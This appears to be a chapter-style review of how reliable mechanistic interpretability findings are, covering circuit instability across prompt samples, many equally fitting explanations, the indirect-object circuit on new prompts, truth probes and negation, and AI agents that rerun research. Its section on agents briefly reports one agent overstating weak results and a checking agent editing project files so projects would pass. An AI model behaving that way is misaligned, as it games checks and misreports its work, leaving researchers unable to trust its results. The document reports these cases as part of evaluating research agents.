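A circuit is also an estimate, because researchers find it by scoring connections on a sample of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuit depends on that sample in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used three tasks: identifying the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt.

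Researchers can compare circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 connections each, 12 of them shared, have an index of 12/28, or 0.43. Identical circuits have an index of 1.

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
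| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn samples. The average circuit here is well below that threshold. One reason is that a connection's true effect varies from prompt to prompt. When they measured effects exactly in GPT-2 by patching one connection at a time, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the fast approximation described earlier, it was often larger than the mean.

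The method's settings mattered even more. On the indirect-object task in the chat version of Llama, two variants of EAP found circuits of six and nine connections that shared only one, an overlap of 1/14 (0.071). But both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts, so the comparison is a warning about the method and only weak evidence that two good explanations can conflict.

Better methods can remove some of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a variant of EAP that is less sensitive to the sample of prompts and as efficient as the improved version, EAP-IG. It also finds that circuits often change when researchers rephrase the prompt template, and attributes some extremely bad scores on individual prompts to how the metric works.

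*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) varied seven choices at once on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, including the method for scoring connections, the way of disabling components, the success metric and the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale published a fixed plan before the main run. One scoring method crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the chosen threshold.

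Mahale was interested in audits, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, and two competent auditors should file compatible accounts. Mahale therefore used a program to turn each circuit into a short statement of whether the model does the task in its early, middle or late layers, and with few or many components. Mahale then calculated the share of pairs of analyses that produced different statements. If six of ten analysts say "early" and four say "late", for example, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 53%.

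In the full set, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the work in many components in early layers (41.1% of analyses), and the next placed it in a few components in late layers (28.5%). Making everyone use the same option for one choice helped only a little:

| Choice made the same for everyone | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Success metric | 59.4% |
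| Way of disabling components | 70.1% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, but this partly reflects their sizes. A third of the circuits had 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. About 18% of all pairs had one of each size, and those pairs can't overlap by more than 0.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at the layers, 27.1% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry information about the model, though an auditor would still want much better agreement. The result covers one task in one small model, and Mahale plans to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M.

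### When several circuits fit

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then other tokens, then "A B C", and should predict "D". They built the sequences from words that were rare, common or in between, and extracted 75 circuits with ACDC, the method that patches one connection at a time.

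A circuit found with rare words also worked on common ones, even though the circuits looked specialised: those for rarer words were larger, and many connections appeared in only some of them. The connections that most of the circuits shared gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules that did use different components, and the same tests detected the difference.

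This seems to contradict Mahale, who found that circuits got different prompts right. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the two studies compared different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method throughout, and their circuits mostly worked well. Mahale mixed methods, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time. The score stayed low even for large circuits, but these were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts.

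The way researchers test a circuit can also hide such differences. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections rejected by the method that found the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

If several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well, statisticians call the problem non-identifiable. More data of the same kind can't solve it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input x, which is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy x, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. Three circuits could explain it:

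| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 0, A forced to 1 | x = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) match the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are the same size. Forcing each node to 1 in turn distinguishes them, since only the circuit with both nodes gives the right answer every time. The researchers knew which interventions to try in this example, but finding the right ones is much harder in a language model, where a backup may take over only on certain prompts.

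Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network small enough to search completely. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logical steps such as "and" and "or" in 535.8 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in all. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't produce a single explanation either. Both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

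Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many other small networks, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Larger networks had far more circuits and interpretations. The number fell as networks were trained on more tasks at once, up to about four, which leaves some hope that a language model's many tasks also reduce it. But they found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, so greater size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

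Unstable circuits could be a sign of non-identifiability, but some of the variation may come from small samples and rough approximations, which better methods could fix.

### The indirect-object circuit on new prompts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the indirect-object circuit both as a set of attention heads and as a simple algorithm that rules out whichever name appears twice. Other researchers tested the two descriptions separately and got different results for each.

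*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) added "Mary was happy" to the usual prompt, between the trip to the store and John giving someone a drink. Both names now appear twice, so the algorithm cannot choose between them. GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. In a harder version, "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

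They ran the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. The scores below are logit differences, where a positive number means the right name had the higher logit.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Both names twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Right name three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did much better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test, which isolates a circuit by replacing everything outside it with average activations. The original circuit had only one route into the heads that detect repeated names, which started from the second "John". On the new prompts, the second "Mary" should have activated the same heads, but the test had cut its route. The circuit could therefore suppress only "John", so it gave the right answer for a reason that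 didn't apply to the full model, where one of the later heads divided its attention between the two repeated names.

The claim about the heads held up better than the claim about the simple algorithm, which failed on the new prompts. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on those prompts, they found every head from the original circuit, along with extra connections from the additional names. The connections overlapped by 92% for the first kind of new prompt and 85% for the second. A group that reran the original code on the original prompts would have confirmed both claims.

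Replications in other models found similar results. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the task in six models, including GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In each one, the researchers extracted a small part of the activation space that they could use to reverse the model's choice of name, but its location varied between models. Using the smallest such parts, they could disrupt the task at one position in the prompt in GPT-2 small, but needed two positions in the other five models.

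Even models with the same design differ in detail. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same size that another group trained from different random seeds. At a strict threshold, the smallest set of heads sufficient for the task had two or three heads in the five models and four in GPT-2 small, where the search covered only a chosen pool of heads. These results are consistent with a claim that models have some compact mechanism for this task, but not with a claim about the exact number of heads.

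### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers trained early truth probes on true and false statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", hoping to find a direction in the activations that represents truth in general. In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that such probes failed on statements containing "not".

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questioned this conclusion and suggested that the outcome depends more on the language model than on the probe. It tested models from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 70B by training a probe on positive statements about a topic and testing it on negative statements about the same topic. It used one layer near the middle of each model and applied a lenient standard, counting any result better than guessing as a success.

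*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) tests every layer and offers a way to reconcile the two views. Probes trained on simple positive statements classified similar statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 systematically reversed true and false, with an AUROC of about 0, where guessing would give 0.5. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds correctly.

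A score near 0 suggests that the early layers hold something closely related to truth. A probe that had learned only whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would make this mistake, since the two still belong together in "Paris is not in France". Testing on thousands of new positive statements wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the early probes would have passed every time.

### AI agents that rerun the research

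Replications like these take people a long time, so researchers have begun to give the work to AI agents. Ten of the 30 projects that Bai and colleagues examined were replications in which an agent received the goal and hypothesis of an established paper and had to design the experiments. In one, the agent studied the indirect-object task and concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But its circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so on average the circuit gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

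Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published answer. This is plausible, because *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* includes an answer showing that Claude, like GPT-5, can describe the circuit from memory.

Most of the obstacles were more ordinary. Across all 30 projects, checks that the code ran and worked as intended failed 60% of the time on average, typically because of missing packages or arrays with an unexpected shape, similar to the software faults described earlier. Agents that wrote their own code often fixed such errors as they went.

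Agents were more successful at checking other people's work. The checking agent that Bai and colleagues built found 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, and another 51 the experts had missed. When it could only read the report or the code, and not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from more than 80% to about 45%. It also needed supervision, because in early tests it sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass.

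*RECLAIM* (2026) measured how often agents can reproduce machine-learning papers in general. They succeeded much less often when they had no code to start from. On papers they had to reimplement, the best agent, Muse Spark 1.2, succeeded 15% of the time, even though the other necessary materials were public. On papers that mainly required retraining a model, the strongest agent got at least a partial result in 67% of runs and the weakest in 27%.

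*Mechanist* gives no matching success rate for interpretability papers, but after an experiment supports a conclusion, a separate agent in its system tests whether the conclusion still holds with other methods, datasets or models. An exact rerun would repeat errors like that of the early truth probes, but this test could catch them.

### Rules of inference or useful results

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argued that the field has good tools for observing a model but no agreed rules for what an observation proves. They propose five principles, plus a general warning that every result depends on how researchers measured it. For an attention head in the indirect-object circuit, the principles would lead to questions like these:

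1. Is a single head the right thing to study, or is the work spread over many heads?
2. The head's output contains information about the repeated name. Does the model use it?
3. Disabling the head changes the answer. What does the head actually do?
4. How do the heads depend on each other?
5. What stays the same with other prompts, models and random seeds?

Answering the fifth question can lead back to the first. For example, the features a sparse autoencoder learns vary with the random seed, but the wider subspace they occupy recurs across seeds. This suggests that the subspace is the better thing to study.

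Hu and colleagues draw many of their examples from neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds immediately sing worse, but they recover if the region is permanently destroyed. The region therefore isn't essential for singing, and silencing it impaired singing by disrupting other regions. Patching can mislead in a similar way, since the rest of a model also responds to the change.

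A pragmatist could reply that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a model will do and lets people control it, even if another explanation would do equally well. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously in their study of small networks. They point to a dispute over distributed alignment search (DAS), in which defenders of DAS argued that its explanations were useful for prediction and control even if they misrepresented the mechanism.

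The reply works when people use an explanation only in the way they have tested it. A probe on a copy of BERT with random weights can still sort film reviews, and someone who only wants to sort reviews needn't care what the network computes. The reply works less well when people rely on an explanation in new situations. Suppose that in the network with nodes A and B, an output of 1 means a dangerous action. The explanation "A causes it" predicts every ordinary output correctly, so a developer disables A. The network still outputs 1, because B alone is enough to cause it.

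A pragmatist would count that as a failed intervention and reject the explanation without any special rules. The pragmatist is right that predictions and interventions are the evidence that matters, but the rival explanations may agree on all the ones tried so far. The indirect-object algorithm did well on thousands of possible prompts before a test with three extra words revealed its failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares the pragmatist's goals, adds that a test of usefulness needs a comparison with random networks, because without one a method that finds nothing can still score well.

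Hu and colleagues' principles are useful in practice mainly because they direct researchers to tests for which rival explanations predict different results. They don't include guidance on how many such tests are enough, or on what to do when no feasible test can separate two explanations. Hu and colleagues support the principles with past cases but haven't measured whether groups that follow them make fewer mistakes.
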